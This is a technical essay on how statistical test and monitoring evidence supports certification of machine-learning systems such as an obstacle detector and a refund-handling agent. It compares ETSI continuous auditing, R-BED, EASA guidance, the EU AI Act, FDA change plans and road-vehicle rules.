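Most of the evidence in a neural network's safety argument consists of measurements rather than proofs, and continuous auditing is a way to organise those measurements. Knoblauch and Großmann, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, proposed the approach in 2023. Their proposal included tamper-proof data collection and a standard interface through which auditors retrieve the data. The European standards organisation ETSI has since made the approach a technical specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026).

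The developer breaks each requirement down into risks, measurable requirements, metrics with thresholds, and automated measurements. The developer records all of this in one machine-readable file, which also configures the auditing software. An assessment runs whenever the developer deploys a new model, at set intervals, and after events such as a large shift in the data. The results determine whether the system's conformity status is issued, adjusted or revoked.

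One of ETSI's examples is a model that forecasts demand for an online retailer. The software compares recent data with the training data using the population stability index:

Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share), summed over the categories

The limit is 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the report marks the system as temporarily non-conformant, and the developer has eight days to retrain it. For the obstacle detector, the index would reach 0.20 when the night share rose from 10% to about 27%. But an ageing camera could double the failure rate without changing the night share, and the index would stay at zero.

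In ETSI's other example, a customer-support assistant passes because 0.3% of its outputs and log entries contain personal data, against a limit of 0.5%. The sample report does not state how many items were checked. If the result was three in 1,000, the exact 95% upper bound would be 0.77%, and the assistant would fail. But ETSI tells developers to document the uncertainty of their measurements, so the problem is with the example rather than the method.

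Knoblauch, in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, acknowledges that translating requirements into metrics can be subjective and that some aspects of quality cannot be measured. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) reports a trial on a system that answers questions about medical images, but the trial applied only part of the relevant guidelines.

*R-BED* instead starts from the approval and specifies when it stops being valid. An approval expires no later than the evidence behind it. A register lists each piece of evidence with the configuration tested, the conditions, the date, the owner, a review date and the components it depends on.

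The framework's invented example is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A server-side check should block any refund above a limit, and the developer first sets the highest acceptable failure rate for this check at 10%. In 25 forced attempts, no excessive refund gets through, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim that the check is reliable enough stays unresolved. After the developer strengthens the control, an independent reviewer makes 60 attempts without a failure, which lowers the bound to 6.0% and supports the claim. A major change to the language model would invalidate this evidence and make the claim unresolved again.

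The two approaches differ most in who decides. ETSI describes a "living certificate" that a certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically. In R-BED, the register only shows that a decision is due, and a named person makes it. Automatic suspension seems sensible for clear-cut cases such as a version mismatch. Automatic renewal is riskier, because a broken data feed can look the same as a system without failures. R-BED guards against this by treating a lack of reports from an unmonitored source as unresolved rather than as evidence of safety.

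### Choosing between the possible decisions

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The evidence is current and within its limits | The e-process is below 100 and the reviews are complete |
| Restrict | The evidence still supports a smaller set of conditions | Failures have risen only at night, so the vehicle drives only by day |
| Suspend | A claim is in doubt and no restriction removes the danger | Failures have risen by day and night for an unknown reason |
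| Recalibrate | The detector still meets its requirement, but the monitor's error rates have changed | The developer sets a new alarm threshold from new failures |
| Recertify | The old tests no longer describe the system or its use | The developer has retrained the detector |

One alarm can lead to several of these decisions in turn. The operator might suspend the vehicle, find that only the monitor has changed, recalibrate it, and return the vehicle to normal service.

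A restriction has to address the cause of the failures. A ban on night driving, for example, works only if darkness is the cause. For serious harms, R-BED requires this kind of restriction, and limiting the amount of use is not enough. Halving the number of deliveries would halve the number of missed obstacles, but each encounter with an obstacle would be as dangerous as before.

### Why resetting a threshold can hide deterioration

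Suppose dirt on the lens makes ordinary images look suspicious to the monitor, and its alarm rate rises from 30% to 45%. The operator raises the threshold until the alarm rate is back at 30%. The vehicle now stops as often as before, but the monitor may be catching fewer failures.

If the new threshold equals the third-lowest of the 15 calibration scores, and the scores of real failures have not changed, the average miss rate rises from 6.25% to 18.75%. If the dirt has also doubled the detector's failure rate to 1%, the share of encounters with an undetected failure rises sixfold, from 0.03% to 0.19%, while the alarm rate looks normal.

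But the dirt may have raised the scores of failures too, in which case the new threshold could be harmless. The operator cannot tell without testing the threshold on new failures. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 15 of them requires reviewing about 1,500 encounters. This takes nine days if reviewers check every encounter, but six months if they check one in 20.

The data that triggered the alarm are a poor basis for the new threshold because they were selected for being unusual. A threshold that fits them may be too lenient for ordinary days. The operator should first find the cause and fix what they can, which here means cleaning the lens. If the threshold still has to change, the developer should calibrate it on data collected afterwards and check it on a separate set.

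The monitor's threshold may change for good reasons, but the certified failure rate should change only if the authority decides that a different risk is acceptable. If the operator responds to each alarm by accepting a rate 10% higher than the last, ten resets raise it from 0.77% to 2.0%, even though each increase looks small. Restarting the e-process after each alarm also discards the evidence collected so far.

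Abeywickrama and colleagues propose that engineers restore or adjust monitor thresholds when they have new evidence, but give no rule for choosing between them. ETSI requires developers to justify each threshold by the system's intended use, context and risk class. R-BED treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. The justification for resetting a threshold should include the cause of the alarm, the old and new thresholds, the data used, the expected miss and false-alarm rates, and the person who approved the change. Writing down the acceptable miss rate before calculating the new threshold makes it harder to choose a value just because it stops the alarms.

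### Which evidence survives a new version

Some of the old evidence can still be used for a new version. R-BED grades each change as a patch, minor or major, and each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. If evidence depends critically on a component, a patch to that component requires a review, a minor change requires a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. If the dependency is peripheral, a major change requires a review and smaller changes require no action. Evidence without declared dependencies needs a new test after anything larger than a patch, which gives developers a reason to declare them.

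It is safer to treat any retraining as a major change, because which of a network's outputs have changed cannot be determined from its weights. R-BED does not model the combined effect of many patches and leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

For the obstacle detector, the evidence might divide as follows.

| Evidence | After retraining the detector | After replacing the camera |
|---|---|---|
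| Bound on the detector's failure rate | Repeat; recorded encounters may be usable | Repeat with new recordings |
| Monitor's threshold and miss rate | Repeat | Repeat |
| Time between alarm and collision | Repeat | Repeat |
| Braking tests | Keep | Keep |
| Share of night driving | Keep | Keep |
| Failures recorded in operation | Keep as history and as test cases | Keep as history |

Braking tests remain valid as long as the new detector passes the same kind of information to the rest of the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such interfaces as versioned contracts that specify what a component needs and what conditions its outputs should meet.

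Comparing every version with the original requirement prevents small increases in the failure rate from adding up. If each version is instead allowed a failure rate up to 0.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, five updates can double the detector's rate from 0.5% to 1%.

### Testing many versions on the same data

Replaying the 3,000 recorded encounters through each new version takes little effort, but the results become less trustworthy each time. A developer who sees which encounters a version failed will adjust the next one to pass them. Eventually the detector may do well on these encounters without having improved on the road.

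Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case. They started with the best possible model, so every modification made it worse. A simulated developer tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases over 50 modifications, each tested at a 10% significance level with no correction for the number of tests. In 75% of runs, this procedure approved at least one inferior model. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's ability to rank cases correctly had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Real developers rarely try to defeat their own tests, so the usual error is probably smaller.

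One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. If the developer tests ten versions and bases each one only on the earlier pass-or-fail results, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible versions. Dividing the 5% error probability by 1,023 keeps the overall confidence at 95%, whichever of these versions the developer builds. For the obstacle detector, this raises the daytime bound from 0.58% to just over 1%, so a tenth version with the same nine misses in 2,700 encounters as the first would narrowly fail the 1% limit.

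The amount of feedback has a large effect on how much data the developer needs. With no failures, 299 encounters are enough to show a failure rate below 1% for one version. For ten versions, the requirements are:

| What the developer learns after each test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten tests are complete | 528 |
| Only pass or fail | 988 |
| Full results, with a fresh test set each time | 5,280 |

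*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) gives the formulas for the first and last figures, and the middle one uses the number of possible versions.

Feng and colleagues also found less wasteful corrections. When a version passes, their procedures reuse its share of the permitted error for later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, the best procedure approved 5.5 improved models on average, compared with two for the simple correction, partly because it requires the developer to specify an update plan in advance.

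Operation also supplies new test data. Ten vehicles, each with eight reviewed encounters per day, produce 3,000 encounters in just over five weeks, and no earlier version has been tuned to them. The developer should keep some of these recordings out of training, or the next test will again use data the system has been tuned to.

### Tracing an alarm back to its test

After an alarm, an investigator should be able to find out why the threshold had the value it did. ETSI requires links in both directions between results, metrics, risks and requirements, with version control throughout. For the obstacle monitor, the investigator would need these records:

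1. the alarm, with its time, score, threshold, images and the fallback's response
2. the versions of the detector, monitor, camera and software in use at the time
3. the history of the threshold, with the reason for each change and who approved it
4. the calibration set, with the score and label of every failure
5. the original test plan and results, including which earlier versions the developer tested on the same encounters
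6. the claims in the assurance case that depend on the threshold, and the certificate that relies on them
7. the decision taken after the alarm, and the evidence for it.

These records must be kept for as long as the threshold they support is in use. ETSI's two examples set retention periods of 180 and 365 days for measurement evidence, which would be too short for calibration data if the vehicle stays in service for several years. Not every party needs all the records. Under ETSI's scheme, the operator receives dashboards and alerts, the assessment body receives test protocols and logs, and the regulator receives the conformity status and any deviations.

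The strictest threshold can be traced to a single test encounter, the one with the lowest score among the 15 calibration failures. If a reviewer later finds that the obstacle in that encounter was detected after all, only 14 failures remain. The threshold should then move to the next-lowest score, and the 95% bound on the monitor's miss rate rises from 18% to 19%. With complete records, the operator can identify every vehicle and certificate that used the old threshold.

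## What regulators require

None of the four regulatory schemes compared here requires the whole chain from test statistics to runtime monitoring. Binding law mostly requires companies to report failures in service and lets an authority act on the reports. The rules for turning a learned component's test results into failure rates and alarm thresholds are largely guidance or drafts.

| Question | Aviation (EU) | High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | Medical devices (US) | Road vehicles (UN and EU) |
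|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers quantify failure rates? | For aircraft systems, yes; for learned components, only in guidance | They must declare accuracy, with no set limit | They must supply performance evidence, with no general limit | EU rules for driverless vehicles require a risk criterion and suggest a figure |
| Must they set thresholds before approval? | In guidance | Yes, for tests before release | Yes, for changes approved in advance | Yes, under the same EU rules |
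| What must they collect in service? | Failures, malfunctions and defects | Performance data over the system's lifetime | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Safety-critical events, with regular reports |
| Who can restrict or withdraw approval? | EASA and national authorities | Market surveillance authorities and, where involved, the certifying body | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The authority that granted the approval |

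The AI Act column describes law that legislators have adopted but whose duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### Aviation: numbers for systems, but not for software

European aviation rules require failures with worse effects to be rarer. For large aircraft, EASA's accepted interpretation allows at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, one hazardous failure in ten million, and one major failure in 100,000.

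According to EASA's 2024 concept paper (Issue 02), these figures normally cover only random hardware failures in a safety assessment, and a recognised development process is assumed to reduce the risk of software errors sufficiently. A neural network is different because its errors are partly statistical. If an aircraft's safety assessment needs figures, EASA asks for a conservative estimate of how often the network fails, even though conventional software doing the same job would not normally need one.

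The concept paper is guidance, but it can become binding on a particular project through a special condition, which EASA can attach to a product's certification when existing rules do not cover a new technology. In one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), EASA directs applicants to its earlier guidance. EASA confirms in its AI roadmap that it already applies the concept papers to certification projects in this way.

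### Objective SA-01 and the nine steps

Objective SA-01 of the concept paper asks for a safety assessment that covers the peculiarities of machine learning. Applicants should choose performance metrics, translate them into failure probabilities, and allow for the generalisation gap. This gap is the difference between a model's error on the data its developer used and its error on new data from the same source:

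error in operation ≤ error on development data + generalisation gap

EASA accepts two ways to bound the gap. One uses the complexity of the model, because a model that can represent more functions can fit its training data by chance more easily. In its simplest form, the bound for a network that takes b bits to write down and has n independent training examples is

gap ≤ √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n )

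For a network with a million 32-bit parameters and a million training images, the bound is 333 percentage points. This is useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. More refined bounds are tighter, but for large networks they seldom come close to the error rates that safety requires.

The other way is to test on data the developer kept out of training. For the obstacle detector, the exact binomial bound computed from such data is 0.77%.

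EASA illustrates the whole procedure with nine steps. The right-hand column applies them to the obstacle detector, although EASA does not regulate road vehicles.

| Step | Obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the model and of the conventional processing around it | Camera images in, obstacle positions out |
| 2. List the ways the component can fail | Missed obstacle, false obstacle |
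| 3. Choose metrics and provisional thresholds | Share of encounters missed, at most 1% |
| 4. Translate the metrics into failure probabilities | 15 in 3,000, or 0.5% |
| 5. Bound the generalisation gap and set a margin | 0.27 percentage points |
| 6. Recalculate the probabilities with the margin | 0.77% |
| 7. Work out how later processing changes them | The monitor lets through at most 18% of misses, which leaves 0.14% |
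| 8. Find where errors are high and reduce their effect | The rate is 2.0% at night, so limit night driving |
| 9. Derive the safety requirements | Limits on the night share, the alarm threshold and the speed |

The procedure covers most of the chain before deployment. EASA notes that the generalisation bounds are averages over all inputs, so a detector can satisfy step 6 and still perform poorly in the dark. Step 8 is meant to catch this. EASA expects applicants to repeat some steps if the margin is too large, so they should keep unused test data for the final round.

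EASA acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analyses is "challenging" and needs further investigation. It distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack of suitable training data, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty caused by randomness such as sensor noise, which will partly remain. It says applicants should address the first kind through training and allow for the second in the safety assessment.

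Under SA-01, applicants should also detect inputs outside the ODD and have functions that keep the system safe when such inputs occur. If they duplicate a function for reliability, they should check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. On the landing aircraft that Paul and colleagues analysed, the three cameras' errors might be correlated at night.

### Why EASA excludes the most critical functions for now

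Aviation assigns each item of software or hardware an assurance level from A to E, with A the most critical. Initially, EASA will not accept AI components that contain items at level A or B, or at the corresponding levels in air traffic management. Roughly, this rules out functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Designers can sometimes lower an item's level when another part of the system provides protection, but they may not do this for items inside an AI component.

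EASA set the limit because it has little operational experience with its own guidance, and because nobody has yet established an acceptable way to meet several demanding objectives at the highest levels. The limit also happens to fit what testing can show. Level C corresponds roughly to major failures, for which the clean-run formula requires about 300,000 failure-free flight hours at 95% confidence, compared with 30 million for hazardous failures and 3 billion for catastrophic ones. 300,000 hours is a lot for a new system, but a developer could approach it with recorded flights and simulation if these resemble real operation closely enough.

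### Data and thresholds in service

Under Objective SA-02, applicants should decide which data the system must record in operation. The data should reveal trends that erode the safety margin and show whether the design assumptions still hold, particularly those about the operational design domain (ODD). Under Objective SA-03, applicants should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for those assumptions in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests using an existing procedure for setting the recurring maintenance checks that operators use to find hidden failures.

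The delivery vehicle's table of assumptions, measures and thresholds has roughly the form that SA-03 requires. Applicants choose the statistical test themselves, so they could meet the objective with either an e-process or repeated significance tests, even though false alarms accumulate when significance tests are repeated.

EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with in-service data to see whether the system still meets its safety objectives. It expects better methods to emerge with experience.

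Binding law already covers part of continuous certification. Under Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft and their parts, the holder of a design approval must collect and analyse reports of failures, investigate potential unsafe conditions and report them. If EASA finds a condition unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive setting out the required action and the deadline. Operators may not fly an affected aircraft in breach of a directive, so EASA can restrict a whole fleet without withdrawing its certificate.

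Part 21 works well for failures that somebody notices, but a slow rise in a network's error rate may never produce an event that a pilot would report. SA-02 and SA-03 address that gap.

The rules for air traffic control come closer to requiring the full chain from test statistics to runtime monitoring. Before changing a system, an air traffic service provider must specify the monitoring criteria it will use to check whether the service still meets its safety criteria. This is a legal requirement for all such changes, including those that introduce machine learning.

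### Drafts and proposals since 2024

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 21 | Binding law |
| Special condition on machine learning (2022) | Binding on projects to which EASA applies it |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard |

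NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is EASA's first step from guidance to formal rules on AI. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the notice sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers only the kinds of system in Issue 02, which assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as its date.

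The main change is in the specifications' legal purpose. In its summary, EASA presents them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains the technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's duty to monitor systems after release is in a different chapter, so in-service monitoring of aircraft will continue to depend on aviation's own rules.

Proposed Issue 03 appeared on 3 June 2026, and consultation closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) says it extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly written knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Monitoring is more important there because there may be no pilot present to notice a bad output.

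mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the draft's opening chapters, describes several provisions that affect certification:

- If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.
- Developers could gather evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real data.
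- An independent automatic system could take over some of the oversight that a person would otherwise provide.
- Risk assessment continues after the system enters service, as in Issue 02.

The lower assurance level would be a notable change from Issue 02, which allows no reductions for items inside AI components. It would also depend heavily on the claim of a net benefit. A monitor that prevents some accidents but causes others through false alarms could lose its net benefit if operating conditions changed, so the evidence for that benefit would also need monitoring.

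The industry standard is meant to supply the detailed engineering practice. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

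### Has anyone certified a machine-learning system this way?

Regulators have approved at least one aircraft system developed with AI, but it is unclear whether that system has the kind of monitoring SA-03 describes. In December 2025 Brazil's aviation authority, Anac (2025), announced a special condition covering neural networks and machine learning when it approved a runway-overrun warning system for an Embraer aircraft.

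EASA approved Embraer's runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) for the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that the system continuously reassesses the landing using speed, weight, flap settings, braking capacity and runway condition. It warns the crew if the remaining runway may be too short, and the captain decides what to do. The article doesn't mention machine learning or any monitoring of the algorithms in service.

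The application suits a first approval because the system only advises the crew and its inputs are a few measured quantities, whose permitted ranges are much easier to check than those of camera images.

PilotEye, a camera system for detecting other aircraft, would be a harder test. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that PilotEye's developers were seeking level C approval from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, had passed two of four audits, and expected certification by the end of 2025. AOPA, a US pilots' association, describes PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems that is undergoing certification by both agencies.

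### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. The Act doesn't set values for these thresholds or mention confidence levels or sample sizes. A provider could set a limit of 1%, see 9 failures in 1,000 cases and pass, even though the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate would be almost 1.6%.

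Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make a system robust.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must actively collect and analyse performance data, from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and use it to check that the system still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act to drop a compulsory common format for these plans. Providers could then fit a plan to their system more easily, but authorities would find it harder to compare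 plans.

Article 43 sets out how a provider shows compliance before release. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part in the assessment for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require one. Its certificates expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw them earlier if the system no longer complies.

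The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed at the outset do not count. This partly settles what "material" means in a rule on recertification, because a provider can decide in advance which planned changes are covered. For unplanned changes, someone still has to determine whether compliance is affected, which for a retrained network means testing it again.

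National market surveillance authorities can require a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner for deaths.

As of December 2026, these duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were missing and member states had been slow to appoint authorities and assessment bodies. It wanted to link the start to the availability of standards, but the final Omnibus set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

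Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to aircraft or ordinary road vehicles. Their own sectors' laws govern them instead, and the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it revises those laws. The obstacle detector's developer would therefore follow vehicle law, not Articles 43 and 72.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US approach to updates resembles the AI Act's rule on planned changes, but is more developed. Since 2022 federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

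The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for changing an AI device have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

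For example, the plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the lower 95% bound on the share of cases detected stays above 90% on an independent test set. The manufacturer could put a retrained version into use if it met this criterion, and would otherwise have to keep the old one. Detecting a different disease would change the program's purpose and require a new application.

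Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it to benefit from the exemption. The manufacturer's own acceptance criteria therefore become regulatory limits. Because a manufacturer may use one plan for many updates, the plan also needs to protect against repeated testing on the same data, the problem Feng and colleagues studied.

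A change plan controls the changes a manufacturer makes to a device, but it does little when a hospital's patients or scanners change and the software stays the same. To find problems caused by those changes, the FDA relies mainly on incident reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA can order a recall or withdraw some kinds of approval only after it learns of a problem.

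Reports probably miss many AI errors. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, asked 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year. 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. An organisation cannot report an error if it does not know whether it has seen one. The survey is too small to estimate how common errors are, and many of the tools it covered were note-taking programs or chatbots.

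The FDA has contracted ECRI to build a national surveillance system for clinical AI. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of hospitals will supply data, and that more than 12 months of results will be analysed for public dashboards and independent reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. The FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices but, according to Yesil, has no central way to track how they perform after release.

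Independent data from many hospitals could reveal declines in performance that no single hospital would notice. But the system will need reliable diagnoses to compare with the software's outputs, and these can arrive months later or not at all. Yesil describes the project as infrastructure rather than enforcement. It would supply evidence for a decision to restrict a device but would not set a threshold at which the FDA must act.

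In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) sees regulation in Britain and the EU making the same shift from approval towards real-world use. He expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to help patients and developers only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring.

### Road vehicles

Most countries outside North America base their vehicle rules on UN regulations, under which a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Its numbers describe how the system should behave, not how often it may fail. For example, in one model, a careful human driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. The automated system is expected to avoid the collisions this driver could avoid.

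An authority can test in an afternoon on a track whether an automated driving system meets a requirement for handling cars that cut in. But passing a few of these tests is weak evidence of how often the system will fail to detect the other car.

Regulation 157 also requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, report critical ones to the approval authority and correct the weaknesses they find. Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, adds a requirement to report at least once a year. If a software update affects an approved function, Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to go back to the authority. None of these rules specifies a statistical test for deciding whether a system has got worse.

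A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service reporting. The UN's expert group on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closer to setting a numerical limit. The manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and derive test targets from them. A footnote suggests a criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on existing accident data, but allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can justify them.

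Safety standards provide some of the engineering detail. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, calls for developers to set acceptance criteria and watch for new hazards in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles throughout its life. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers only development and contains no mandatory requirements. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, though authorities often accept them as evidence of good practice.

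In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is usually no federal approval to withdraw. The federal road-safety agency requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving and can force a recall. Some states also issue permits. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety concerns and misleading information from the company.

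That decision was triggered by a single crash in which the vehicle's fallback, pulling over, caused part of the harm, and not by a failure-rate threshold. A regulator would be foolish to wait for a statistically significant test result after such a crash, so statistical limits can add to the other grounds for suspension but not replace them.

### The dispute over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits want claims that an outsider can test. A requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy gives an assessor little to enforce, and two providers can read it quite differently. Levy and Perl propose one such numerical limit, a fixed acceptable failure probability.

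A numerical limit can reveal a gap that descriptive rules would hide. The delivery vehicle's failures totaled 0.25% of encounters, or one every 20 hours at 20 encounters an hour. The vehicle would meet the EU's suggested limit of one death in ten million hours only if no more than one in 500,000 of these failures were fatal. The developer would have trouble defending that assumption.

Critics object that such figures suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Showing a death rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would need ten years. The manufacturer therefore has to support the figure with simulations and assumptions, and the confidence level does not account for errors in them. Precise figures may also draw attention away from hazards that nobody has counted.

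Figures from two developers are comparable only if the rules also fix the test conditions, the share of tests run in each, and the unit of exposure. For example, if the obstacle detector's developer had run 2% of the tests at night instead of 10%, the same detector's expected failure rate would have been 0.37% instead of 0.5%.

The other objection concerns who makes the value judgements. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that standards under the AI Act involve hard ethical questions, and that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle them. Their examples are concepts such as fairness, but the point also applies to failure rates. A 1% limit on the average failure rate lets a developer offset a high risk to people who walk at night with a low risk to those who walk by day. Whether that is acceptable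 is an ethical question, although it can look like an engineering one once it is part of a technical standard.

This is a good argument for having an accountable authority choose the limit in public, but a weaker one for no limit at all. Without a limit, the provider still decides how many failures are acceptable, usually with less scrutiny.

The objection about false precision is strongest when the permitted failure rate is very low. Direct testing can check a limit of 1% per encounter, or even one failure in 10,000 demands, and regulators could reasonably require a bound stated with its confidence level, test conditions and sampling method. A limit of one in a billion is too low to test directly, so whether the AI component alone met it would depend mostly on the applicant's assumptions. Such a target therefore makes sense only for the whole vehicle or aircraft.

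## Applying the chain to general-purpose models and agents

The obstacle detector does one job, and someone who watches the recording afterwards can usually tell whether it missed anything. A language-model agent is harder to certify. The model chooses each step, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the results, and continues until it gives a final answer. Users make requests in ordinary language, so they can ask for anything.

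Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, retrieves the returns policy, makes a decision, pays up to £100 if the policy allows it and writes a reply. The shop tests one fixed version on 2,000 past requests chosen at random, and the agent gets 8 wrong. The observed failure rate is 0.4%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 0.72%. The arithmetic is the same as for the obstacle detector, but the shop first has to define a trial, the permitted conditions and a failure.

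### Counting trials

One trial is a whole case, from the customer's first message to the final reply, because the steps within a case depend on each other. An agent that opens the wrong order may then apply the wrong policy and pay the wrong amount, so one mistake can produce three failed steps. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, likewise does not count correlated actions within an episode as independent trials.

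The failure rate of single steps doesn't determine the share of cases that contain a failure. If a case has 20 steps and each fails 0.5% of the time, that share can be anywhere from 0.5%, if all 20 steps fail in the same cases, to 10%, if no case has more than one failed step.

Testers often run each task several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If they run each task m times, and the results for one task have a correlation of ρ, then N runs are worth about

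N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate cases. If the shop had run 200 requests ten times each, with ρ at 0.5, its 2,000 runs would be worth only about 364 cases. Rewording one request many times, as RoMA does with sentences, has the same limitation. It measures how stable the agent is on that request but provides little evidence about other requests.

### Permitted conditions when users can ask anything

A vehicle's developer can set ranges for speed and light, but a customer's message has no comparable variables. The shop can define the operational design domain (ODD) more firmly by what the agent is able to do:

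- the versions of the model, its instructions and the returns policy
- the tools it can call and the records it can read
- the largest payment it can make
- the kinds of request and the languages it accepts.

Ordinary software can enforce the first three. The last requires a classifier that reads each message and passes unsuitable ones to a person, and this classifier will make mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests lie outside the ODD and the classifier lets 5 of them through. If the agent got all 5 wrong, the bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.72% to about 1.2%.

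### Deciding what counts as a failure

The payment records show immediately whether the agent refunded more than the order was worth or paid twice. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a photo shows real damage. Wrong refusals are probably the easiest failures to miss, because many customers will simply give up. The shop therefore has to review random cases, as the obstacle detector's operator does.

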